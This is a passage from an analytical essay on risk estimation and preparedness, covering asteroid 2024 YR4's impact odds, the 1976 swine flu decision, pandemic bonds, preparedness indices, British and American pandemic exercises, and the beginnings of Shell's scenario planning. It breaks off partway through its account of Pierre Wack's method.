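A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. After the odds passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first official impact notification on 29 January 2025. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) calculated 2.8% on the same day and explained that the odds had risen because the region the asteroid might pass through was shrinking and Earth filled a larger share of it.

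| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After observations in May 2025 | ruled out | 4% |
| After observations in February 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

The odds of an Earth impact fell over several days instead of all at once because an asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of a real track than near its ends. As new data moved the middle away from the Earth, the Earth ended up in the thin tail of the distribution. The Moon was still well inside the distribution, so the odds of a lunar impact rose.

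de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough detail to reproduce the 4%. The asteroid's predicted position along one axis had a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. It would hit the Moon only if it fell within a window 2,630 kilometres wide, whose centre was about 9,800 kilometres from the prediction. A normal distribution puts 4.2% of its probability in that window.

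The asteroid was by then too faint for any ground-based telescope until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. It was half a standard error from its predicted position, which was consistent with the stated uncertainty. The new images cut the standard error to 720 kilometres and left the range of paths that would hit the Moon 28 standard errors away. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and it cannot hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Three groups within the team measured the images separately, a useful precaution after the experience with Apophis.

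Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched archive images from 2016 for earlier sightings of the asteroid. They found faint candidates, which implied that it would miss the Moon at a distance of about 22,000 kilometres. The two estimates, made by different methods, differ by little more than one standard error.

The misses of Apophis and 2024 YR4 are weak evidence of whether the odds were well calibrated. If the peak odds of 2.7% and 3.1% were exactly right, there was a 94% chance that both asteroids would miss. The position of 2024 YR4 in the Webb images was a better test because astronomers could use it to check the orbit calculation without waiting to see whether the asteroid hit.

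### What rehearsals add

Besides estimating the odds of an impact, someone has to decide who should announce a threat, which telescopes should follow it and who should try to stop it. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a response to an imaginary collision with the asteroid Icarus. Chapman calls this the first serious study of what society might do, but says it led nowhere because no institution was concerned with the problem.

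Institutions for handling asteroid warnings now exist and hold exercises, as health ministries do for pandemics. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that astronomers routinely rehearse the whole sequence from discovery to impact, often guided by IAWN and a companion group that plans space missions. When 2024 YR4 appeared, astronomers had a 1% threshold for issuing a notification and several centres calculating the odds independently, both of which Marsden lacked in 1998. As the asteroid faded, IAWN helped observers spread their work across several large telescopes, where time was scarce. How much the rehearsals contributed is unclear, since astronomers had also learned from the real alarms of 1998 and 2004.

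The alarm ended before anyone had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a region. Harris and colleagues had noted in 2015 that countries had not agreed on who would carry out a deflection, pay for it or take responsibility if it failed. Rehearsals can expose missing agreements like these before a real emergency.

Officials may also need to practise waiting while an impact remains possible. De Wit and colleagues expect new surveys to find many more asteroids tens of metres across. These quickly become too faint to track from the ground, so the odds of impact for some could stay uncomfortably high for years. Without the Webb images, the 4% chance of a lunar impact would probably have stood until 2028.

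## Pandemic probabilities and preparedness scores before COVID-19

In March 1976, American health officials asked President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza virus but refused to give him any odds, whereas astronomers published every change in the odds for asteroid 2024 YR4. The probability of a pandemic is harder to estimate than that of an asteroid impact, because viruses mutate and people respond to them. But pandemics are frequent enough that several estimates of the danger can be compared with what followed.

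### The swine flu decision

In January 1976, a flu virus related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918 infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One recruit died, investigators confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 men had caught the virus. Nobody found human-to-human spread anywhere else. But few people under 50 had antibodies, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever a virus with surface proteins so different from those of recent strains begins to spread among people.

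In *The Swine Flu Affair*, written at the request of Ford's successors, Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision from files and interviews. They found that the estimate changed each time someone passed it on.

| Date in 1976 | Who | Likelihood of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most members of the expert advisory committee, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), in a memo | "strong possibility" |
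| 15 March | A senior health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the budget director | "will" happen |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "very real possibility" |

Nobody on the committee gave a probability at the meeting. Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough for action because no politician could tell voters afterwards that the odds had seemed too low. In his note, he also predicted a million American deaths, assuming that the virus would be as deadly as the one in 1918. The experts had no evidence of that. If a member thought there was a 2% chance of spread and a separate 2% chance of such severity, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500, and even at 20% for each it was only 1 in 25.

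In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) claimed that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 influenza pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff had brought it up. But Sencer's memo included the 1918 death toll among its opening facts.

The officials refused on principle to state their judgements as numbers. According to *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, doctors thought it unprofessional to give such numbers without laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were proud of having refused.

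A stated probability would have been useful, though. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts that year and weighed the costs and benefits of vaccination using a 10% chance of an epidemic. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. At 10%, the expected loss is $600 million, and a $137 million vaccination programme could pay for itself by preventing about a quarter of it. At 2%, the expected loss is only $120 million, so even a perfect vaccine would not have been worth the money on these figures. The committee's private range therefore included both probabilities that would justify vaccination and probabilities that would not, but nobody could see this because nobody had stated the range.

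The 10% figure also helps check the interviews, because Schoenbaum and colleagues published it in September 1976, before anyone knew whether a pandemic would occur. Experts interviewed after no pandemic appeared may remember giving lower odds than they did.

Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. The virus still showed no sign of spreading. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it on that scale.

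No pandemic came, but this hardly tests the private odds of 2% to 20%, which left an 80% to 98% chance of that outcome. It does show that Mathews was wrong to say "will". It also counts somewhat against the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had thought a pandemic very likely. Kilbourne had argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. He based that pattern on only two intervals, and in 2005 the same newspaper reported that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic.

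One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stop and store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have manufactured the vaccine at once, because the egg supply imposed a deadline, and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Sencer's staff had dismissed this option because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread influenza across the country in that time. The objection has some force, since even the sceptical state officials who said they could have moved quickly after a second outbreak spoke of needing two months. But stating a trigger in advance would at least have made officials compare the danger of waiting with the danger of vaccinating 200 million people against a virus that might have disappeared.

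### Bird flu and the pandemic that came instead

By 2005 some experts were willing to give numerical probabilities. H5N1, a bird influenza virus, had infected and killed people in Asia but did not spread easily between them. That October, De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields at a meeting about the threat. Their question was precise enough to check later. They asked for the probability that H5N1 would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, able to pass through at least two generations of human infection.

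The medical experts' median answer was about 15%. *Communicating Uncertainty*, a later article on the survey in Issues in Science and Technology, puts most of them around 10%, with a minority higher. The non-medical experts, many of whom worked in technology, gave much higher odds. The article suggests that they had noticed how worried the medical experts were and inferred that those experts thought a pandemic was likely. But a 10% chance was enough to worry the medical experts, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected.

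The medical experts also saw almost no chance of adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs if the virus began to spread, while the other group was much more hopeful. Both groups predicted similarly high numbers of casualties.

H5N1 did not become an efficient transmitter in those three years. The medical experts' median forecast implied an 85% chance of that outcome, while a 70% forecast of efficient transmission implied a 30% chance, so the result favours the medical median by a little less than three to one. This is mild support for the medical experts, though a single question is weak evidence about their calibration.

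In spring 2009, a few months after the survey's three-year period ended, an influenza pandemic began. The virus was an H1N1 strain from pigs, and it was far milder than the experts had feared H5N1 would be. The survey had asked only about H5N1, so even sound estimates would not have covered this pandemic. A planner deciding whether to stock hospitals would have needed to ask about any new virus.

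The public could not tell from either episode whether officials had exaggerated. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the extensive coverage of H5N1 never gave the probability of efficient transmission. An official who privately put that probability at 10% could have made the same speech as one who put it at 70%.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds to help poor countries pay for fighting epidemics. Investors received high interest, paid mostly by donor governments, and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The Bank also arranged $105 million of similar cover through swaps, a form of insurance contract. Investors will not buy a catastrophe bond without an estimate of the chance of a payout, so a modelling company, AIR Worldwide, produced one. Models of this kind simulate many possible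 years of outbreaks and count how often the conditions are met.

Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory, gives the results for the two classes of bond.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, three other fevers |
| Bonds sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.9% | 11.5% |
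| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled average loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Share lost to COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |

If the modelled chances are annual, as is usual for such bonds, the chance of a loss over the three-year term was about 14% for Class A and 26% for Class B. COVID-19 caused a loss in both. One event at those odds is not surprising, and because each class covered several diseases, the figures do not show how likely the modellers thought a coronavirus pandemic was. The modellers did include coronaviruses, whereas Japan's tsunami planners had not included an earthquake like the one in 2011.

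The payment conditions caused more problems than the probabilities. For a coronavirus, payment could be made only if at least 12 weeks had passed after the outbreak began. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) also lists at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases across the eligible countries. Class A required more than 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance.

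An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo showed the difficulty before COVID-19 did. By December 2018 it had killed enough people for a 30% payout from Class B, but it had not crossed a border. It eventually killed almost 2,300 people, but the bonds paid nothing. The Bank instead used a separate cash fund, which a committee could spend at its discretion, to send $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one.

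The 12 weeks ended on 24 March 2020. On 9 April AIR Worldwide ruled that growth in the borrowing countries was not yet exponential. Gulf Times put the global death toll at more than 100,000 when it reported the decision. China counted as a borrowing country, and its epidemic was slowing by then, which Artemis suggests may have held the growth figure down. A week later AIR Worldwide found that growth had met the condition as of 31 March. The facility paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, and allocated it to 64 countries on 27 April. All of the money had reached them by the end of September.

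Bond traders had recognised the danger much sooner. In the last week of February, bids for Class B averaged about half of face value, and by 2 March some were as low as 5 cents on the dollar. These bonds rarely traded, so the prices are rough, but they implied an almost total loss more than six weeks before the official ruling.

The World Bank argues that the money came early for the poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of the world's recorded cases when the conditions were met. This is partly right, though countries that do few tests also record few cases. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, notes that the Bank planned to spend $160 billion on the pandemic over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told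 Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex "to reduce the probability that the financing would be triggered". Investors would have demanded more interest for a bond that paid out at the first sign of an epidemic, when the money would have been most useful. The Bank let the scheme lapse in July 2020.

### Yearly odds from past epidemics

The simplest estimate of pandemic risk uses the historical rate of roughly three influenza pandemics per century over the past 300 years, which gives about a 3% chance in any year and 26% in any decade. The same rate gives a 9% chance over three years, lower than the 15% that the medical experts in 2005 gave for H5N1 alone, although their estimate was for two generations of spread, which can happen without a pandemic.

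Counting pandemics gives 1918 and 2009 equal weight, so later researchers also estimated severity. Before COVID-19, Madhav and colleagues (2017), in *Pandemics*, used simulated outbreaks to estimate a 1% chance per year of an influenza pandemic that kills about 6 million people or more. After COVID-19 emerged, Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to four centuries of epidemics and estimated the chance of one as severe as COVID-19 at about 2% per year.

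The second figure covers all new diseases, while the first covers only influenza, and the two measure severity differently, so the second is not simply a correction of the first. Like the Chelyabinsk explosion, COVID-19 is a single event and provides little evidence for one rate over the other. The chance of at least one such pandemic in 20 years is 18% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher.

### The Global Health Security Index

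Preparedness scores contain no probabilities, but many people read them as forecasts. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. A few months after the index was published, both countries were recording some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a separate scheme, the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts and national officials score a country's capacities from 1 to 5.

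Haider and colleagues (2020) compared both scores with deaths per million up to July 2020. Higher-scoring countries had reported somewhat more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluations. Once they adjusted for the share of people over 65, neither score predicted deaths. Abbey and colleagues (2020) studied only OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, and also found that the overall index did not predict how well these countries had coped.

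Defenders of the index replied that reported deaths were a poor test of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90 of those deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 300 and records 30. Reported deaths would make the first country look three times worse, even though its actual death rate was a third of the second's. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was much deadlier for older people.

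Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores had lower estimated excess mortality, adjusted for age. Defenders of the index had predicted this, but richer countries also tend to score higher, so the correlation does not establish that preparedness saved lives. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) had earlier studied 177 countries in the Lancet, also correcting for under-reporting and age. They found no meaningful link between either score and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where trust in government and in other people was higher.

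The 2020 correlation between higher preparedness scores and worse outcomes therefore seems to have come mostly from bad data and older populations. Whether the index predicts anything after correcting for these depends on the outcome measured and the method used. It clearly failed to identify its two top-ranked countries as likely to struggle.

Its defenders also argue that an index is meant to show governments which capacities they lack, and that it cannot predict whether leaders will use the ones they have. That purpose is reasonable, and the index had given the United States a very low score for access to health care. But people can easily mistake a single ranking for a forecast, and a score based largely on published plans and laws can't show whether officials can carry them out. Governments tested that through exercises such as Britain's Exercise Cygnus.

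## Pandemic exercises and worst-case planning before COVID-19

In October 2019, academics, officials and business leaders met in New York for Event 201, an exercise in responding to an imaginary pandemic. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months. Two months after the exercise, China reported cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

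Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, published in August 2020, called the timing and the choice of virus prescient. An exercise's resemblance to COVID-19 is a separate matter from whether it found real problems or changed anything, and the answers often differ. An exercise can resemble a later pandemic without teaching anyone much, or expose a serious weakness that nobody then repairs.

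| Exercise | Organiser | Imaginary outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | US biosecurity think tanks | Smallpox, released in an attack on the United States |
| Alice, 2016 | UK health officials | MERS, with 50 confirmed cases in England |
| Cygnus, 2016 | UK government | Influenza affecting up to half the UK population |
| Clade X, 2018 | Johns Hopkins University | A respiratory virus engineered in a laboratory |
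| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | US health department | Influenza from China that infects 110 million Americans |
| Event 201, 2019 | World Economic Forum and partners | A coronavirus that kills 65 million people worldwide |

Event 201's resemblance to COVID-19 is not especially remarkable. Organisers had run dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades, covering several diseases, and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks. The exercise's imagined death toll was also about nine times the 7 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported by March 2024, although the true toll of COVID-19 is probably much higher. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum, one of the organisers, wanted to frighten leaders into preparing for the next pandemic rather than to forecast it.

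### The American exercises

The players in Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, a similar exercise in 2005, had to make decisions as news of a smallpox attack came in. Power struggles between federal and state leaders slowed them down, hospitals could not treat everyone, and the vaccine ran out. Soon after Dark Winter, the US government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine, and in 2006 Congress passed a law to improve the country's response to health emergencies. Tom Inglesby, whose centre at Johns Hopkins helped to run both exercises, thinks the exercises and the fresh memory of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks encouraged Congress to act.

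This is the best American evidence that an exercise changed policy, though the real attacks might have led to the same changes without it. The vaccine stockpile directly addressed one of the problems in the game, but it was no use against other diseases. The power struggles were harder to fix, and similar confusion appeared in later exercises.

In Clade X, which Inglesby and his colleagues held in Washington in May 2018, half of the infected people had few or no symptoms, so the virus spread unnoticed and travel bans did not stop it. Medical supplies ran short, federal and state leaders issued conflicting messages, and a vaccine took more than 20 months. Apart from the slow vaccine, these events matched the American experience of COVID-19 more closely than Event 201's death toll did.

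The organisers drew six recommendations from the exercise, listed in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018). They included developing vaccines, drugs and rapid tests within months instead of years, and investing in a stronger public health system. According to Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, biosecurity specialists then paid too much attention to vaccines. He thought the United States was good at containing a handful of cases and at ending an outbreak once it had a vaccine, but had neglected the "middle game", in which thousands of health workers have to test people, trace their contacts and help them isolate.

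The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China and it took hold in Chicago. Officials at every level struggled to find equipment and agree on procedures. The department acknowledged in its report that it had neither clear authority to lead the federal response nor the money to pay for it. It had not fixed these weaknesses when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. The online magazine Think Global Health argued that the blame extended back well before the Trump administration, because experts had been warning about the same problems for twenty years.

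The exercise also did not rehearse a failure of laboratory testing. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part, told Scientific American that organisers of such simulations often overlooked laboratory testing. On 6 February 2020 the CDC began sending out its own coronavirus test kits, and three days later laboratories were reporting that the kits did not work. Some laboratories had developed alternatives but had to wait until 29 February for permission to use them, so the country lost about three weeks.

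Event 201 was held too close to the pandemic for a fair test of its effect. It may have helped the people who ran such exercises more than the officials they wanted to influence. On 26 January 2020 Inglesby posted a list of urgent preparations, including protective equipment and very large numbers of reliable tests. By then the government's only public action had been to screen travellers from China at a few airports.

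### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

*Module 1 report*, by the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024), gives the fullest account of the British exercises. Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016 and brought together the health department, NHS England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious diseases. Its scenario began with three patients in hospital with MERS and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts.

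The participants asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary, whether to house people in hotels and what to do about contacts without symptoms. They ended with 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

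The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them, but nobody wrote the South Korean paper or finished the work on quarantine. In September 2020 the department conceded that a better understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories after its own outbreak and could quickly expand testing in January 2020.

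Participants in Exercise Alice identified many of the measures that Britain had to improvise four years later. The exercise was small, and its scenario of 50 MERS cases was nothing like a pandemic, but identifying those measures was more useful to planners than a scenario with the right number of deaths would have been.

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in Britain. They worked through four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, starting in the seventh week of a pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could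 not expand enough. One plan was to move hospital patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of extra support.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee chaired by Theresa May, the prime minister, discussed the results. It agreed to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but left all three items out of its work plan. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the ministerial committee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

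Some of the follow-up to Cygnus helped. The work plan included a draft law for an influenza pandemic, and according to the UK government (2026), an earlier draft of this kind gave officials a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although it lacked some of the powers they needed. But the main finding of Cygnus was still true when COVID-19 arrived.

Secrecy weakened the follow-up. Only 8 of 42 local emergency forums had taken part in Cygnus. The association representing English and Welsh councils obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and learned of Alice only in 2022. Its chief executive said councils would have planned differently if they had known quarantine might matter.

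### What the players did not rehearse

No British exercise before 2020 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, so players could practise only coping with the outbreak. Nobody therefore had to consider how long people would stay at home, who would pay their wages or what would happen to schoolchildren. Officials acknowledged in 2022 that the national risk assessment still had no full analysis of such measures, even though the first lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

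The American exercises included plenty of confusion among leaders, but none explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency. The omission is understandable, because officials would find it awkward to rehearse a president's refusal to take their advice, and an exercise works only if the players try to solve the problem. Even so, it meant that participants tested the country's tools assuming its leaders would want to use them.

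Spread without symptoms was central to Clade X, and the participants in Alice discussed isolating contacts who felt well, so critics who say planners overlooked it are only partly right. Planners did fail to carry the idea over into preparations. England's targets for stocks of protective equipment now allow for infection by people without symptoms, but the health department made this change after COVID-19.

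Taiwan is the main example of exercises that seem to have worked. After SARS killed more than 70 people there in 2003, the government held an outbreak exercise every year for 17 years. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19. The exercises probably helped officials act quickly, but Taiwan also restricted travel early, and its public remembered SARS. J. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wondered whether simulations alone can persuade governments to prepare, or whether people must first live through an epidemic. The contrast between South Korea and Britain after 2015 supports his doubt, since both had studied the same MERS outbreak but only South Korea had suffered it.

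### Britain's reasonable worst case

The exercises took their assumptions from the national risk assessment, a classified document with a public version called the National Risk Register. Officials chose one reasonable worst-case scenario for each group of risks. They had two for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new disease |
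|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, about a quarter of the number in the 2019 influenza scenario and a thousand times the number in a smaller scenario that officials had based on SARS, which never spread within Britain. In 2013 their expert committee had called an outbreak on the smaller scale likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department then planned as if a larger outbreak of this kind did not need a scenario.

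Officials left out a pandemic of a new non-influenza disease because they assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. The rules did not require this. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. After SARS and MERS, hardly anyone could have argued that such a pandemic was that rare.

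Hallett rejected the claim, made by some witnesses to the Inquiry, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Earlier warnings support her. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, warned against assuming that another SARS outbreak would be controllable, and asked for more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of research priorities included SARS, MERS and "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that could cause the next pandemic.

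Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach, saying that planners could not prepare for everything, that they used scenarios to identify capabilities they could adapt, and that her unit lacked the staff to write several scenarios for each risk. Experts across the West also agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett thinks it still is. Hammond's argument about staff is weaker because the missing scenario, a coronavirus that spread like influenza, was not obscure. Adding it would have made planners ask how many tests and contact tracers they had.

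The general plans meant to cover other diseases were also thin. From 2008 to 2019, successive risk assessments referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### A worst case that assumed no response

The influenza scenario explicitly left out the effect of any countermeasures, because how well they would work against an unknown virus could not be predicted. The scenario for a new disease assumed that contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The gap between 820,000 deaths in the first scenario and 200 in the second reflected different assumptions about the response as well as different diseases. Neither scenario described a virus that would spread widely if left alone but that a large effort might suppress.

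British planners took the estimated 820,000 deaths more or less as given and prepared to cope with them, even though the estimate assumed that nobody intervened and was a strong reason to work out how to intervene. Much of the work after Cygnus therefore concerned hospital triage, staff absence and mortuaries. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that the country had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it also needed a plan in case it failed to stop one.

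Officials had received warnings about this kind of misreading. In 2010 Deirdre Hine reviewed the response to the swine flu pandemic and reported unease that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and later told the Inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

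Hallett recommended that the government replace single worst cases with a range of scenarios, consider prevention, and study how one emergency can set off another. She also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, since they can seldom estimate it well. But a government cannot prepare equally for every disaster it can imagine, and it needs some idea of the odds to choose among them. Officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, in line with the historical rate, but they made the mistake of applying that figure to one disease and preparing for that disease.

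### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its classified assessment in 2022. In March 2026 it published a new strategy, and its *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) commits all four nations to prepare for diseases that spread by any of five routes, such as through the air, by touch or through insects. The health department is adapting its respiratory pandemic plan to the other four routes and intends by March 2027 to finish a draft law covering every kind of pandemic. Yet the worst case quoted in the strategy is still a single respiratory pandemic with no countermeasures, which would kill 840,000 people, almost the same number as in the 2019 scenario.

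Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. According to the minister's statement in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), it simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The organisers deliberately chose a virus unlike those behind recent pandemics. They divided the exercise into emergence, containment and mitigation phases, so players had to try to stop the virus before coping with it. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings.

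The early findings were the familiar ones that players needed clearer rules about who decides what, especially in local areas, and that departments had to coordinate better over who should receive scarce protective equipment. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that local forums had already complained of inconsistent guidance in a smaller rehearsal, Exercise Solaris.

The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised to publish the full findings by winter. It has also promised to hold one major exercise a year and publish the results, which would at least prevent another report from being withheld, as those on Alice and Cygnus were. Publication makes neglect easier to notice, but each action still needs funding and someone responsible for it. The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period.

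Planning for linked emergencies has improved more slowly. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* described most British resilience plans as out of date because they still dealt with one crisis at a time, rather than several that coincide or trigger each other.

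## Shell and corporate scenario planning

Hallett wanted the British government to replace its single worst case with a range of scenarios. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell had planned this way since the early 1970s. Its planners are famous for warning its directors about the oil crisis of October 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo on Western countries that supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. In a brochure marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell wrote that the price of crude rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks, and claimed that the company had responded faster than its competitors. Much of the method's reputation depends on this story, which insiders and historians have disputed.

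### From forecasts to scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that forecast the company's finances six years ahead. The same year it put Ted Newland, a company veteran, in a small office and told him to think about the future (Wilkinson and Kupers 2013, *Living in the Futures*). In a study of the year 2000, Newland predicted that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, and doubted that the industry could supply them without provoking conflict with producing countries (Turnbull 2022, *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*). In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, joined an exercise run by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who by then sold scenarios to corporations. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson 2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, treats this exercise as the start of Shell's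 scenario work.

Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) reports that they reached much the same conclusion as the year 2000 study. Spare production capacity was about to run out, the Persian Gulf would have to supply the difference, and its governments would have good reasons to limit output.

Other planners at Shell were still forecasting in the old way. In January 1971 they produced "A Probabilistic Approach", a paper on the revenue that governments would take from oil exports. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in 1974, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the paper apparently did not allow for oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. It left out the largest price rises, much as the old list of earthquakes off Fukushima left out the largest earthquakes.

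The first full set of scenarios, in 1971, described four futures. In one, growth continued as before. In the other three, producing governments tripled their tax on oil, the world economy slowed, or coal and nuclear power took market share from oil. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but the directors could not act on it. Wack decided that it only restated uncertainties they already knew about and gave them no basis for judging between the four futures.

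### Wack's method

Wack's solution was to separate what was already determined from what was still uncertain. He explained that once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can say that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later.

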